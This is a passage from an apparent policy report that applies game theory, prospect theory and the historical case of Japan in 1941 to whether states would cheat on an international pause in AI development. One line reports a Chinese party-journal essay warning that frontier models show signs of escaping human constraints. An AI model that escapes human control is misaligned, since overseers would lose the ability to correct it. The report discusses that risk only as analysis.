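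The example assumes that Washington wants only to avoid disaster. Katzke and Futerman make this assumption throughout because the usual argument for racing is defensive. A government that also wanted to dominate others would have a reason to build even if it trusted its rival completely, and could still face a prisoner's dilemma. Their claim that a treaty would need little enforcement is therefore least reliable for the leaders described earlier as the hardest to deter.

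### When only the country behind wants to race

The countries in these games are equals, but a leader and a follower may judge the same danger differently. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and pausing to make AI as safe as possible. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Four kinds of strategic situation, or "worlds", can result:

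- **Preemption:** both states race, because they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because racing offers too little to justify the danger.

Which world the states are in depends on the cost of catastrophe, the frontrunner's lead, how much more the winner gets than the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. The next table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The cost of catastrophe is given relative to the value of winning safely.

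| Cost of catastrophe | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the Subversion case, the laggard has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both sides pause, but a 38 percent chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. It accepts the risk of losing control of AI because it expects to lose otherwise. The frontrunner does better by continuing to pause, since it still has a 62 percent chance of winning and doesn't add to that risk.

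Subversion is a serious problem for an agreement because the frontrunner's caution gives the laggard its chance. A laggard that knows its rival will keep pausing has no reason to fear a return to open racing. This fits Gan's finding that the follower is the party that most needs to be deterred.

Reducing what the winner gains makes a pause easier to sustain. For evenly matched states, a mutual pause becomes stable when catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, catastrophe would need to be only about 0.8 times as bad. Greater uncertainty about the technology also makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither state can be confident that racing would bring victory.

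In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence safely, so pausing still leaves each a chance at the prize. That resembles Plan A, under which development would resume after five years. A permanent ban would remove that chance, so both states would probably need a greater fear of catastrophe to stay in it.

### Why shared ruin might deter nobody

Tan's model concerns the final decision in a race, when a state could deploy AGI now or let its rival deploy first. Deployment costs I and has a probability π of being safe. If it is safe, the state that deployed gets the whole prize, V, and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. The expected payoffs are:

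- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it, so deploying first is better whenever:

**V > I / π**

The size of the catastrophe from losing control of AI does not affect a state's decision, because the state does not avoid that catastrophe by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

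Tan gives only the formulas, but some simple numbers show how they work. Suppose deployment has an 80 percent chance of being safe, costs 1 and would do 20 units of damage to each state if it went wrong. A state then prefers deploying to being second whenever the prize is worth more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. But it breaks even only when the prize covers the expected cost of ruin as well:

V = (1 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 6.25

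Tan calls the range of prize values between 1.25 and 6.25 the suicide region. If the prize is worth 4, a state that deploys first can expect (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 20) − 1 = −1.8, while a state whose rival deploys first can expect −4. Each state therefore has reason to deploy first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss from ruin were 100 instead of 20, the break-even prize would rise to 26.25, but the prize above which a state prefers deploying to being second would stay at 1.25. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. It might persuade both governments that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but that loss would still cancel out when each compared deploying with being second.

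### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The risk of catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because, if a state holds back, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of catastrophe. When states keep an agreement, nobody deploys, so a state that cheats creates a danger that would not otherwise exist and has to count the full expected loss from a catastrophe. In the example, it would cheat only for a prize worth more than 6.25.

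Tan obtains the same formula for a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain from a first strike to justify it. AI rivals that kept an agreement would be in a similar position, at least until one suspected the other of cheating.

Tan also recognises that countries in Abraham and colleagues' model decide whether to start a race, while those in Tan's model are already in one and treat the rival's acceleration as given. A similar cancellation occurs in the RAND game, because once one country accelerates, the shared harm falls on both whatever the other does.

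Most real decisions would lie somewhere between these cases. Let h be the chance that the rival will deploy if the state holds back. Holding back then carries an expected ruin cost of h(1 − π)D, and breaking the agreement is worthwhile when:

**V > [I + (1 − h)(1 − π)D] / π**

With the same numbers, the prize needed to make cheating worthwhile is 6.25 if the rival is certain to comply and 5.75 if there is a 10 percent chance that it will deploy. It falls to 3.75 at 50 percent and to Tan's 1.25 at 100 percent. Fear of catastrophe therefore helps protect an agreement that already works fairly well, but it deters cheating less as states come to expect their rivals to deploy.

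Holding back can also be worthwhile when the rival is certain to deploy eventually. In Tan's model, AI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on it, but the comparison between deploying and holding back uses the same level of safety for both. Suppose instead that one state's restraint lets its rival take longer, and the rival's chance of deploying safely rises from 80 to 90 percent. The state's expected loss from ruin if it waits falls from 4 to 2, and the prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 1.25 to 3.75.

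Even in an all-out race, a penalty on the state that deploys would not cancel out, because it would not fall on the rival. If it were certain, a penalty of 4 would restore the 6.25 threshold. Tan proposes a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To cover the whole social cost, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin, which Tan accepts is impossible when ruin means the end of civilisation. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

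States would also be less afraid of coming second if they were guaranteed a share of the benefits. In the example, a 44 percent share would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. But states would have to believe the guarantee, and one with a decisive advantage might break it.

Tan expects monitoring to help while both states are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time to work on safety. Once they are close, monitoring might reduce safety, because a state that learned its rival was about to deploy could rush out an unsafe system. Plan A would face this problem when the pause ended and both countries resumed development, so they would need rules for deployment as well as for the pause.

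### The saviour premium

A state may think that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first would then seem to reduce the risk to everyone. Tan calls the extra incentive a saviour premium and calculates it by multiplying the cost of ruin by the difference in safety:

**saviour premium = D(π_self − π_rival)**

Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. With a ruin cost of 20, the premium is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment. If the government is sure that the rival will otherwise deploy, it will deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. If the difference in safety were larger, it would give something up to deploy first.

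In this case, a greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. If ruin counted as a loss of 100, the same five-point difference would be worth 5. A warning shot could also speed up the race, particularly if each government blamed the other's engineers. Tan finds similar reasoning among the heads of AI companies, who have justified their own rapid progress partly by concern for safety.

Both governments can believe they are the safer developer, but at least one would be wrong. Secrecy would make that mistake harder to discover, because outside researchers could not test a secret programme's systems and its own staff might hesitate to report problems that could expose or delay it.

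If the rival keeps the agreement, there is no rival deployment to prevent, so the premium disappears. It returns in proportion to the chance that the rival will cheat. In the same example, where the rival's AI is 75 percent likely to be safe, a 10 percent chance of cheating would lower the prize needed to justify a breakout from 6.25 to about 5.6. A state that wanted to protect the world from its rival's AI would usually do better to strengthen inspections. Sharing safety research could also help by narrowing the difference on which the premium depends.

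### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

The risk of losing control of AI deters a state from cheating, but it also deters the state that is supposed to respond. Gan examines this in a version of the model that replaces the main example's milder risks with those from the simulation of AI development. In this version, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for cooperation through a three-year pause.

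When the race is this dangerous, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. An 80 percent risk leaves it only a 20 percent chance of enjoying its half of the control. That chance is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while restarting adds 0.6 in development costs alone. The follower can work this out, so the threat to restart is not credible. Better monitoring would not help, because the leader would not respond to a breakout even if it detected one.

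Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's high-risk variant, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. But growing computing power also shortens the time available to respond, and by month 10.4 deterrence requires more than the countries will accept. The agreement can therefore deter cheating for only about four months, and both countries would have to get through the first six months without a credible threat.

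A much safer race causes a different problem: avoiding it is worth less to the countries, so they will pay less for inspectors. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of losing control, a race from the start of the pause carries 28 percent. The threat to restart is then credible immediately, but at Gan's usual monitoring cost, the agreement is workable only until month 0.1. Halving the cost extends it to month 5.3.

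These results depend on whether the risk comes from one programme or from having two. If a state cheats while its rival stays paused, only the risk from the cheater's own programme lowers T. The extra risk from having two programmes discourages the rival from restarting, but does not make unanswered cheating less tempting. With the other values in Gan's main example unchanged, the threat to restart fails once the risk from a two-sided race exceeds 53 percent.

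Valuing survival more highly can also undermine the threat. The next table uses the same risks as the main example and changes only the value placed on survival.

| Value of survival | Compliance (C) | Breakout (T) | Open race (R) | Waiting (S) | Does an unanswered breakout pay? | Would the rival restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Yes | No |
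| 10 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | No | No |

The middle row is the most dangerous for an agreement. When survival is worth between 3 and 8, leaders value it enough to avoid an open race, but each would still attempt a secret breakout if it expected the other not to race. Below 3, the threat of a race can deter them from cheating, and above 8, they don't want to cheat.

Leaders may also differ dangerously in how much they value survival. If one values it at 10 and the other at 1, the cautious leader will not restart, so the other can cheat without fearing a race. A government that talks constantly about extinction might encourage a reckless rival to cheat, unless it has another way to respond.

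Penalties that don't require anyone to build more AI are most useful here. In the middle row, a breakout gains only 0.3 over compliance. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of exposing the cheater, a penalty of 0.6 would remove that gain even if nobody restarted AI development. The trade sanctions considered earlier were that size, so they could be enough to deter a leader who already finds a breakout almost too dangerous.

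### How governments see the danger

In Gan's main example, the risk of losing control would be enough on its own to deter a leader from a lone breakout only if the leader put that risk above 34 percent. Roussel and colleagues' figure is 15 percent, less than half of that. To be deterred, a leader who accepted the lower figure would have to value survival far more than Gan's example assumes, or face some other penalty as well.

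Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognise the danger. They point to a 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That October, the Biden administration required developers to share safety test results with the US government. The next month, 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to link such institutes in a network.

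This is good evidence that the subject has entered official policy, but weaker evidence that leaders would give up a chance at dominance. A government gives up little by signing a declaration or funding a research institute. Rendall and colleagues note that American policy has also moved in the other direction, with the Trump administration promising to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the AI race. A president could fear losing control and still say such things, but these statements give China little reason to assume that the president has that fear.

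Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

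The essay is uncertain evidence of Chinese policy. The party probably wouldn't print such a warning in its theory journal if senior leaders considered the idea absurd, and Xi made a similar point in Shenzhen when he called for AI to remain under human control. But an essay about global governance can also serve diplomacy by presenting China as the responsible power. It does not commit the government to stop any project, and Delaney reports scepticism among influential people in China, which suggests that opinion there is divided.

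The essay could still be useful if American officials believed it. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires both sides to share an assessment of the risk and to know that they share it. Repeated public warnings from China might reassure American officials in a way that private fear would not, especially if China also accepted inspections that a state planning to cheat would refuse.

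A government can also fear losing control of AI while trusting its own engineers. The strongest frontier models are American, so a Chinese official could read the Qiushi essay mainly as a warning about American AI and decide that China needs to build advanced AI first. The fear would deter Chinese or American leaders from a breakout only if it extended to AI in their own hidden data centres.

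## How do leaders' attitudes to risk change the answer?

Two leaders who agree on every payoff and probability, including the chance of losing control of the AI, could still disagree about whether to cheat if one is more willing to take risks. The 32 percent threshold applies to a leader who is indifferent to risk, which few people are.

### Bending the payoffs

As in Becker's model of crime, a leader's utility, u, measures how much a payoff matters to that leader. A leader is risk-averse if each extra unit of payoff matters less than the one before, so that the graph of u flattens as it rises. Such a leader would prefer a guaranteed payoff of 2 to an even chance of 0 or 4. A leader is risk-seeking if each extra unit matters more than the one before, so that the graph gets steeper.

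With no added penalty, the deterrence threshold becomes:

**p\* = [u(T) − u(C)] / [u(T) − u(R)]**

Taking square roots of the payoffs is a simple way to represent caution. It turns the compliance value of 2.5 into 1.581 and the breakout value of 3.2 into 1.789, and leaves the open-race value at 1. The threshold is then 0.208 / 0.789, or 26 percent. Squaring the payoffs represents a taste for risk and gives a threshold of 3.99 / 9.24, or 43 percent. The thresholds in the table are this report's own calculations.

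| Leader | Utility of a payoff x | Breakout worth a certain 3.2 | Breakout worth a certain 10 | Breakout with a 20% chance of 12, otherwise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 26% | 73% | None needed |
| Risk-neutral | x | 32% | 83% | 32% |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 43% | 95% | 82% |

Attitudes to risk make fairly little difference in the first column of thresholds, which treats 3.2 as a payoff that an undetected cheater is sure to receive. In the earlier breakdown, 3.2 was the average of a 20 percent chance of dominance, worth 12, and an 80 percent chance of an open race, worth 1.0. The last column uses that gamble instead of the sure payoff. The cautious leader would then rather comply even without inspectors, while deterring the risk-seeker requires an 82 percent chance of timely detection. When a breakout offers a small chance of an enormous prize, the leader's attitude to risk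 can matter more than the quality of the inspections.

These figures are only a guide. Compliance and an open race both carry a risk of catastrophe, but the figures treat them as certain outcomes, which makes compliance look better to a cautious leader than it should. The figures also depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff would leave the neutral leader's threshold at 32 percent but move the other two thresholds in the first column to 28 and 40 percent.

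### What a leader counts as a loss

A utility function gives each person one attitude to risk, but the same person can be cautious about one choice and reckless about another. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain this. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point rather than by its absolute level. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (Vieider and Vis, 2019) calls this reference dependence.

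Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, illustrates the theory with two choices from Kahneman. Most people prefer a certain $900 to a 90 percent chance of $1,000. But when they must choose between losing $900 for certain and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000, most take the gamble. In each choice, both options have the same average outcome. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

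The starting point, or reference point, is usually the present situation. A leader who regards life under the agreement as normal would see a successful breakout as a gain of 0.7 and timely detection as a loss of 1.5. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments that people value a gain of x at about x^0.88 and feel a loss of the same size 2.25 times as strongly. The leader is then indifferent when:

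p × 2.25 × 1.5^0.88 = (1 − p) × 0.7^0.88

This gives a threshold of 19 percent, well below the neutral leader's 32.

Another leader might take a successful breakout as the reference point, perhaps because the country was leading before the pause and the public expects it to win. Compliance then looks like a certain loss of 0.7. Timely detection would cost 2.2, but a successful breakout would avoid any loss. The factor of 2.25 cancels out because every outcome is now either a loss or zero:

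p × 2.2^0.88 = 0.7^0.88

The threshold is now 37 percent, and it would be 56 percent with a more sharply curved function, such as the square root used earlier. A leader in this position might gamble on a breakout just to avoid feeling that they have fallen behind, without wanting to dominate anyone. The laggard that races while its rival pauses may have this motive as well as a strategic one.

An agreement might therefore become safer as governments get used to it. This would be less likely if one side's chips kept improving while export controls held the other back, since the weaker side would keep comparing itself with a rival that was pulling ahead. Negotiators could also influence the reference point by presenting the pause as protection for what each country already has. But Kobayashi points out that prospect theory has no developed account of how people choose a reference point. An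 analyst who picks one after the event can make almost any decision fit the theory.

### Long shots and near-certainties

People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 10 percent chance of a gain influences a decision about as much as a 19 percent chance should.

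Overweighting small probabilities could make an otherwise unattractive breakout appealing. The earlier breakout with a 10 percent chance of dominance was worth only 2.1, but a leader who treated 10 percent as 19 percent would value it at about 3.0. Deterring that leader would require a 27 percent chance of timely detection.

The same habit can help inspectors when they are unlikely to catch anyone. A leader might treat a 5 percent chance of a loss as if it were 11 percent, so a few unpredictable inspections could deter more than their success rate would justify. The habit works against inspectors when they are very likely to catch cheaters, because this leader treats a 90 percent chance of a loss as only about 77 percent. The threshold for a breakout worth 10 is 83 percent, so inspectors who would catch nine cheaters in ten might still fail to deter this leader.

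These estimates come from people choosing between sums of money with stated odds. A leader considering a breakout would have to guess the odds and might round a small chance of being caught down to zero.

### How politicians choose

Politicians might be more cautious than the people in these experiments, or careers that depend on winning elections might attract people who like taking risks. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel with a problem devised by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the first became one in which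 400 people would die.

The supporting materials for the study give the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens.

| Wording | Politicians choosing the gamble | Citizens choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Lives lost | 80% | 71% |

Describing the outcomes as deaths nearly doubled the share of politicians who gambled. This effect was unclear among the Israeli politicians, but there were only 29 of them. Politicians gambled somewhat more often than citizens under both wordings, but the margins of error overlap, so the data don't establish that politicians are bolder.

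In another part of the study, 84 percent of 382 politicians would spend another $100 million to rescue a government loan programme that had fallen short of its target, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more inclined to persist with a failing commitment. But a larger shortfall did not make the politicians more willing to continue, so they may instead have had more faith in government programmes. They also had a stronger preference than citizens for whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo, which is encouraging for an agreement that has lasted long enough to become the status quo.

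In other studies, politicians depart from strict calculation, but the results differ on how they compare with other people. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament behaved as prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less strongly than other people. Similarly, Fatas and colleagues, in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, found that politicians were closer to the rational model than students were. *In a League of Their Own* compared Dutch local politicians with students and found little difference between the groups.

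The exception is a survey of the German parliament in late 2011. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) found that members were far more willing to take risks than the public and significantly more willing than self-employed people. The politicians rated themselves, however, and may have overstated their willingness to take risks in order to seem bold.

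The evidence is good enough to show that experience in office does not make people immune to framing. It is a much weaker guide to how far a president or party leader would go, because most of the politicians studied were legislators or councillors answering questions with no real lives at stake. Historical cases involve higher stakes, but there are far fewer of them.

### Japan in 1941

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years without winning. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets in response, and Britain and the Netherlands did the same. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), the resulting embargo cut off 80 percent of the oil Japan needed, leaving stocks for at most 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. Japan would have to withdraw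 from both Indochina and China to have the embargo lifted.

Japan's leaders knew the United States was far stronger. Its industrial base was about ten times as large, and Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. Japan's leaders also believed waiting would make their position worse. Their navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, and its planners expected that figure to fall to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

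On 5 September the emperor summoned the army and navy chiefs and questioned them in front of the prime minister, Prince Konoe. According to Konoe's memoirs, included in the *Hearings* of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, the navy chief, Admiral Nagano, compared Japan to a seriously ill patient who might slowly decline without an operation. Surgery, he said, could be extremely dangerous but offered some hope of saving the patient's life.

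Konoe wanted to keep negotiating. Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that in October Konoe urged the war minister, General Tojo, to give way on withdrawing troops from China. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo replaced him. At a conference on 5 November, Tojo argued against withdrawal by listing Japan's losses so far in the war in China, including more than 100,000 dead and wounded. Record also quotes him as fearing that two or three years of inaction would reduce Japan to a "third-class nation". The government made its final decision for war on 1 December and attacked six days later.

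Japan's plan in 1941 was to seize South-East Asia, fortify the Pacific islands and make the fighting so costly that the United States would accept a compromise. Morton thinks the plan was not entirely unrealistic at the time but badly misjudged how Americans would react to Pearl Harbor.

### Was it a reasonable gamble?

Nagano's patient closely fits prospect theory, since he must choose between a sure loss and a dangerous chance of avoiding it. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, looked for this pattern in transcripts of the leaders' meetings. They found that the riskiness of the policies the leaders recommended varied with their reference point, and concluded that the leaders went to war to avoid what they saw as certain losses.

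Kobayashi accepts the general idea but finds three faults in their study. It treats leaders from rival organisations as a single decision-maker. It also begins in July 1941, when negotiations were already failing, so it can't separate fear of loss from the pressure to agree within an isolated group. And it doesn't explain why a compromise with the United States felt like such an enormous loss.

Kobayashi's own explanation focuses on the army. Over three decades, its officers came to see control of Chinese resources as essential to fighting a future war, and each disappointment led them to expand further. Withdrawal would have meant giving up that ambition and accepting a humiliating place in an order dominated by Britain and America. Kobayashi concludes that war was inevitable from the army's point of view. That seems too strong, because by his own account the army did briefly reconsider.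 In 1938 its general staff drew up a plan to reduce its forces in China, then dropped it when commanders there objected.

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks Japan's 1941 decision for war can be explained without any special psychology. Record reports that Sagan considers the decision rational in the sense that the leaders consciously pursued consistent aims after "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". In *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War*, Levi and Tetlock (1980) tested whether stress had made the leaders' thinking simpler as the crisis deepened. They found only weak evidence that it had, which lends Sagan's view some support.

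Some invented numbers show where the two readings part. Suppose that keeping the empire was worth 10 to Japan's leaders, submission 1 and defeat 0. Even a leader indifferent to risk should then have chosen war if it had more than a 10 percent chance of success. But defeat would also cost Japan its empire, along with an immense number of lives. If defeat was worth −20, war made sense only with a better than 70 percent chance of success:

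10p − 20(1 − p) > 1, so p > 0.7

The leaders' plans don't show that kind of confidence. One planning document offered only the possibility that a change in American public opinion might end the war. The army had never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, and Record finds that the leaders refused to discuss openly what defeat would probably mean. Warner Schilling, whom John Mueller quotes, called their expectation of a compromise peace "a hope nourished in their despair at the alternatives".

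Sagan's reading therefore explains the leaders' aims better than it explains their estimates. They had reasons to dislike both options, but they imagined submission vividly and defeat only vaguely. A government considering an AI breakout could make the same mistake if its officials studied in detail the danger of coming second but put off considering what would happen if the breakout failed.

The embargo also shows how a penalty can push a state towards the gamble it is meant to prevent. American officials expected economic pressure to restrain Japan, but it made doing nothing look like a slow defeat with a known date. Chip restrictions that kept tightening on a complying country could have a similar effect, especially if its leaders also thought complying meant giving up its standing as a great power.

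### Whose attitude to risk?

The main objection to applying any of these theories to states is that a government isn't a person. Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, notes that researchers developed and tested the ideas behind prospect theory on individuals rather than groups. Foreign policy also rarely offers the safe option that the experiments include. An agreement to pause AI, for example, would still leave some risk of catastrophe and of cheating by the other side.

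Group discussion can make people either more cautious or more willing to take risks. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups often settled on riskier advice than their members had given separately. Later experiments found that discussion tends to push a group further in whichever direction it already leans. A cabinet of cautious people might therefore become more cautious, while one chosen for its determination to win the AI race might become bolder. Kobayashi adds that groups can become more attached than individuals to a failing policy if nobody questions it early.

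Making politicians answer for their choices doesn't have a consistent effect either. In Sheffer and colleagues' disease experiment, 54 percent of the politicians gambled when the scenario made them more accountable and 60 percent when it did not, a difference too small to mean much. But when Sheffer and Loewen surveyed 440 local politicians in the United States for *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (2019), reminders of accountability made some of them take more risks.

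Japan's leaders held 56 meetings related to the decision for war between April and December 1941. The army left it to the navy to say whether Japan could beat the United States, and in October the navy minister would not take a position on whether to continue negotiating. The historian Eri Hotta, whose book Kingston reviews in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, argues that Japan's decision-making system ensured nobody felt responsible for starting the war.

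The most important factor may be which decisions need everyone's consent. Suppose the three leaders in the first table share power and each expects a 35 percent chance of timely detection. If a breakout would bring a certain 3.2, the cautious and neutral leaders oppose it and the risk-seeker favours it. Requiring either unanimity or a majority would prevent the breakout. But if the risk-seeker runs an intelligence agency with its own chips and budget, the other two may not get a vote.

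In Japan, the need for consent made war more likely, because the army could block a withdrawal from China, and without a withdrawal there would be no deal with the United States. An AI agreement would face a similar danger if a military or security service could veto inspections at its own sites. The agreement would be safer if inspections went ahead by default and each country's law required several independent officials to approve any large, undeclared training run.

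## Do short time horizons and regime type make cheating more likely?

Even a cautious leader may attempt a breakout if the rewards would come soon and the penalties would fall on a successor. Most people care less about a cost the later it arrives. Economists represent this by discounting future payoffs at a yearly rate, r, so that a payoff of X arriving in t years is worth this much today:

X / (1 + r)^t

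If a leader discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a penalty of 10 that arrives in five years is equivalent to a penalty of 10 / 1.05^5, or 7.8, today. At a discount rate of 20 percent it is equivalent to 4.0, so the less patient leader fears the same penalty about half as much.

### Late penalties and slow prizes

The chance of losing office works like extra discounting. Suppose a leader discounts at 5 percent, has a 15 percent chance of losing power each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Each year of delay then multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.85 / 1.05, or about 0.81, the same as a discount rate of 23.5 percent. The penalty of 10 is then worth only 3.5.

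A short horizon also lowers the value of a prize that takes years to win. The last column of the table uses the earlier gamble, with a 20 percent chance of dominance worth 12 and otherwise an open race worth 1.0, but dominance now takes five years to arrive while everything else arrives immediately.

| How the leader treats the future | Penalty of 10 in five years | Threshold if the ruinous penalty of 1.8 comes five years late | Threshold if dominance takes five years, with no penalty |
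|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 10 | 17.5% | 32% |
| 5% a year | 7.8 | 19% | 11% |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 24% | None needed |
| 5% a year, plus a 15% yearly chance of losing office | 3.5 | 25% | None needed |

Impatience makes cheating more attractive in the third column and less attractive in the fourth. At discount rates above about 7 percent, the leader would rather comply than wait five years for dominance. If all payoffs were equally delayed, discounting would reduce them proportionally and the threshold would stay at 32 percent.

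Cheating is therefore most dangerous when breakout is quick and the penalty is slow. In Gan's example, the follower can overtake its rival in 12 months. The penalty could come much later if governments react slowly, as the United States did when it took eleven years to respond to Russia's missile. An impatient leader would also discount the value of complying with Plan A, much of which lies in the future because development resumes only in 2040.

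The United States and China might have different time horizons. Plan A's pause would begin in 2035, and the American president who began it would face an election or leave office before it was half over. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so its leader could hope to remain in office for the whole pause.

Few leaders are completely indifferent to what happens after they leave office, since they may care about their country, their party or their reputation. A dictator who expects prison or death after losing power has a strong reason to fear any penalty that threatens the regime, even a late one.

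### Patience in a repeated game

So far each payoff has covered the whole future. Now suppose that two states receive payoffs every year and that both comply until one cheats, after which they race forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A state that always complies expects:

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T once and R in every later year:

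T + δR / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that complying is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, or:

**δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)**

This has the same form as the deterrence threshold without an added penalty, so Gan's values again give 32 percent. In the detection problem, the cheater ends up with R with probability p, whereas here it is certain to end up with R, but only later, and δ measures how much that later outcome matters to it.

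Almost any leader is patient enough to meet this condition if the rival retaliates within a year. Even the leader with a 15 percent yearly chance of losing office has a yearly discount factor of 0.81. But if the rival takes five years to respond, the cheater receives T in all five, and the relevant discount factor falls to 0.35, barely enough to deter cheating. If the yearly chance of losing office were 20 percent, that five-year factor would be 0.26, and the leader would cheat.

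The threat of permanent retaliation needs a future in which to retaliate. If a successful breakout brings lasting dominance, the cheater receives T in every later year and nobody can take it away. A breakout that the rival catches in time brings R every year instead. Cheating is then worth:

[pR + (1 − p)T] / (1 − δ)

Compliance is worth C / (1 − δ). The discount factor cancels, leaving the original requirement of a 32 percent chance of timely detection. A leader's patience no longer helps deter cheating, because it raises the value of permanent dominance and permanent cooperation by the same proportion.

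### A game that AGI ends

Abraham and colleagues build such an ending into a repeated version of their RAND game. In each round, both countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. With probability n, AGI does not arrive, and each country collects an interim return from its incremental AI progress before the next round. (This probability is p in the paper, but p already stands for timely detection here.) With probability 1 − n, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the game ends.

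So n acts as the discount factor. A country that expects AGI next month has little to fear from a rival's threat to retaliate next year, however patient its own leaders are.

Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Let H be a country's interim return when both hold back, J its return when it accelerates alone and K its return when both accelerate. As in the one-shot game, A and B are the benefits of being first and second, x is the slower country's chance of being first, and c is the shared harm from acceleration. After cancelling what appears on both sides of Abraham and colleagues' condition, holding back is better when:

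**c + [n / (1 − n)](H − K) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(J − K)**

The left side is what a country keeps through lasting restraint, which avoids the shared harm and brings the better interim return for as long as the game is expected to continue. The right side is what it gains from cheating for one round, through a better chance of being first if AGI arrives and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

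In the earlier example, accelerating alone was worth 2.4 and the shared harm was 1, which made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the interim returns are 1 for mutual restraint, 1.5 for accelerating alone and 0.5 for mutual acceleration. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 1.1, so restraint is easy to sustain. At a 60 percent chance, the left side is 1.3 and the right side is 1.8, so restraint fails. The threshold is about 45 percent.

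An agreement could therefore work for years and then fail once AGI seemed imminent, even if the inspectors and leaders stayed the same. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but acknowledge that it may rise as research accumulates. Countries that expected the rise would have a reason to cheat before it happened.

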